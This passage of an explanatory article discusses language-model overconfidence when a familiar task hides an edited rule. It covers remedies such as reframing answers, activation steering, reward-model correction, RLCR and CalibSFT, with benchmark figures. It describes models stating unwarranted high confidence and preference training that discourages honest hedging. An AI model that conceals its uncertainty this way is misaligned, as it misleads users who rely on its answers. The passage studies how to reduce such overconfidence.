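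If the model does substitute the familiar task without any doubt, each of the four explanations gives a reason why its confidence would stay high. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward it for mentioning that another formula might apply. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't change this, because if the model gives 104 a 95% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.80. Preference training discourages the hedge that would alert the user. Once 104 is in the conversation as the model's own answer, the model becomes more confident in it.

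The internal estimate might not help either. Miao and Ungar trained their probes on standard questions, where a problem that looks like an easy conversion usually is one. A probe might therefore predict success on the edited question too, and the model would then have no accurate estimate to report. But the model's activity might reflect the conflict between the manual and the familiar formula, and a probe trained on such conflicts could detect it. Heo and colleagues' probes detected clear violations of an instruction but did poorly on subtle ones.

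### Reframing, steering and correcting the reward model

Because of the own-answer effect, the easiest remedy is for a user, or software acting for the user, to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be correct. When the six models stated their confidence as a percentage, this lowered their average ECE by 17.9 points on MMLU, 8.0 on GSM8K and 6.3 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. On GSM8K, ECE improved by less than one point for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, perhaps because they already solved nearly all of the problems.

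These are all standard benchmarks. In the device manual example, presenting 104 as the user's answer might prompt the model to check it against the page. But if the model checks by repeating the Fahrenheit conversion, it will approve 104 again, because reframing removes the model's extra confidence in its own answers but doesn't change the habit that produced 104.

Miao and Ungar's remedy, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it states its confidence. They used 11 versions of a prompt to get high and low confidence ratings for the same questions, then subtracted the average activity for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity raises its stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowers it. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering lowered average stated confidence from 87.8% to as little as 11.4%.

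To improve calibration, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then chose the steering strength that would bring its stated confidence to that level. On the MATH test, this cut ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give factors of about four, eleven and three.

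Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also requires a separate run for the confidence rating, and the researchers averaged 50 ratings per question. The calibration results come only from unaltered MATH problems and appear to be for base models, although tuned models are usually more overconfident. Steering makes the stated confidence match the probe's estimate, so the model would still be overconfident on an edited rule if the probe failed to react to the edit.

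Leng and colleagues instead corrected the reward model by training it further to prefer high confidence scores on the better response of each pair and low scores on the worse one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the corrected reward model lowered ECE on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training.

They tested this method on six standard question sets. It relies on which response people preferred and doesn't check whether that response was right. If the people comparing responses didn't read the manual closely and preferred 104 to 110, the corrected reward model would learn to favour high confidence in 104.

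### Calibration training before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. One existing method, RLCR, scores each response by:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence is between 0 and 1. A right answer with 95% confidence earns almost 1 point. A wrong answer loses 0.90 points at 95% confidence, but only 0.09 at 30%. The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence matches its true chance of being right.

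Wang and colleagues found that models seldom state low confidence, which is an obstacle for reinforcement learning because it can only strengthen responses that the model produces. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

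Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and every response gets a target confidence:

target = half of the question's success rate + half of the response's correctness

If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 0.6. A right response gets a target confidence of 0.8 (0.3 + 0.5), and a wrong one gets 0.3 (0.3 + 0). The average target over all 50 responses is still 0.6. Wang and colleagues then select equal numbers of responses for each target, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses, but it learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones, so it isn't trained to reproduce mistakes.

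The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The maths column averages eight tests, and the general column averages eight others that cover factual knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | General accuracy | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.3% | 34.4 | 45.4% | 46.9 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 31.5 | 43.9% | 51.5 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 14.2 | 46.4% | 25.5 |
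| RLCR only | 65.3% | 14.5 | 44.0% | 31.2 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6 | 45.7% | 18.2 |

Adding CalibSFT also lowered ECE for the four other calibration-based reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, although for one of them ECE on maths fell by only 1.4 points. A small Gemma 4 model's average ECE over six tests also fell, from 23.4 to 12.5 points.

On the general questions, CalibSFT on its own made the model less overconfident on average, but its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, fell from 65.7% to 61.2%. Reinforcement learning with RLCR afterwards raised it to 71.3%.

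Wang and colleagues describe the general questions as out of distribution because the model trained only on maths. These questions cover a different subject and look different from the training questions. A rule-changing edit is harder to notice because the question looks almost the same but needs a different answer. A model could learn to be less confident about trivia and still give 104 with 95% confidence.

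CalibSFT might still work for edited rules if its training included some edited rules. Suppose a checking program accepts only 110, and the model answers 104 in 40 of 50 attempts and 110 in the other ten. The success rate is 0.2, so each response of 104 gets a confidence target of 10% and each response of 110 gets 60%. If the training contained only ordinary Fahrenheit conversions, the model would be right almost every time, and CalibSFT would teach it to state high confidence on any question that looks like one.
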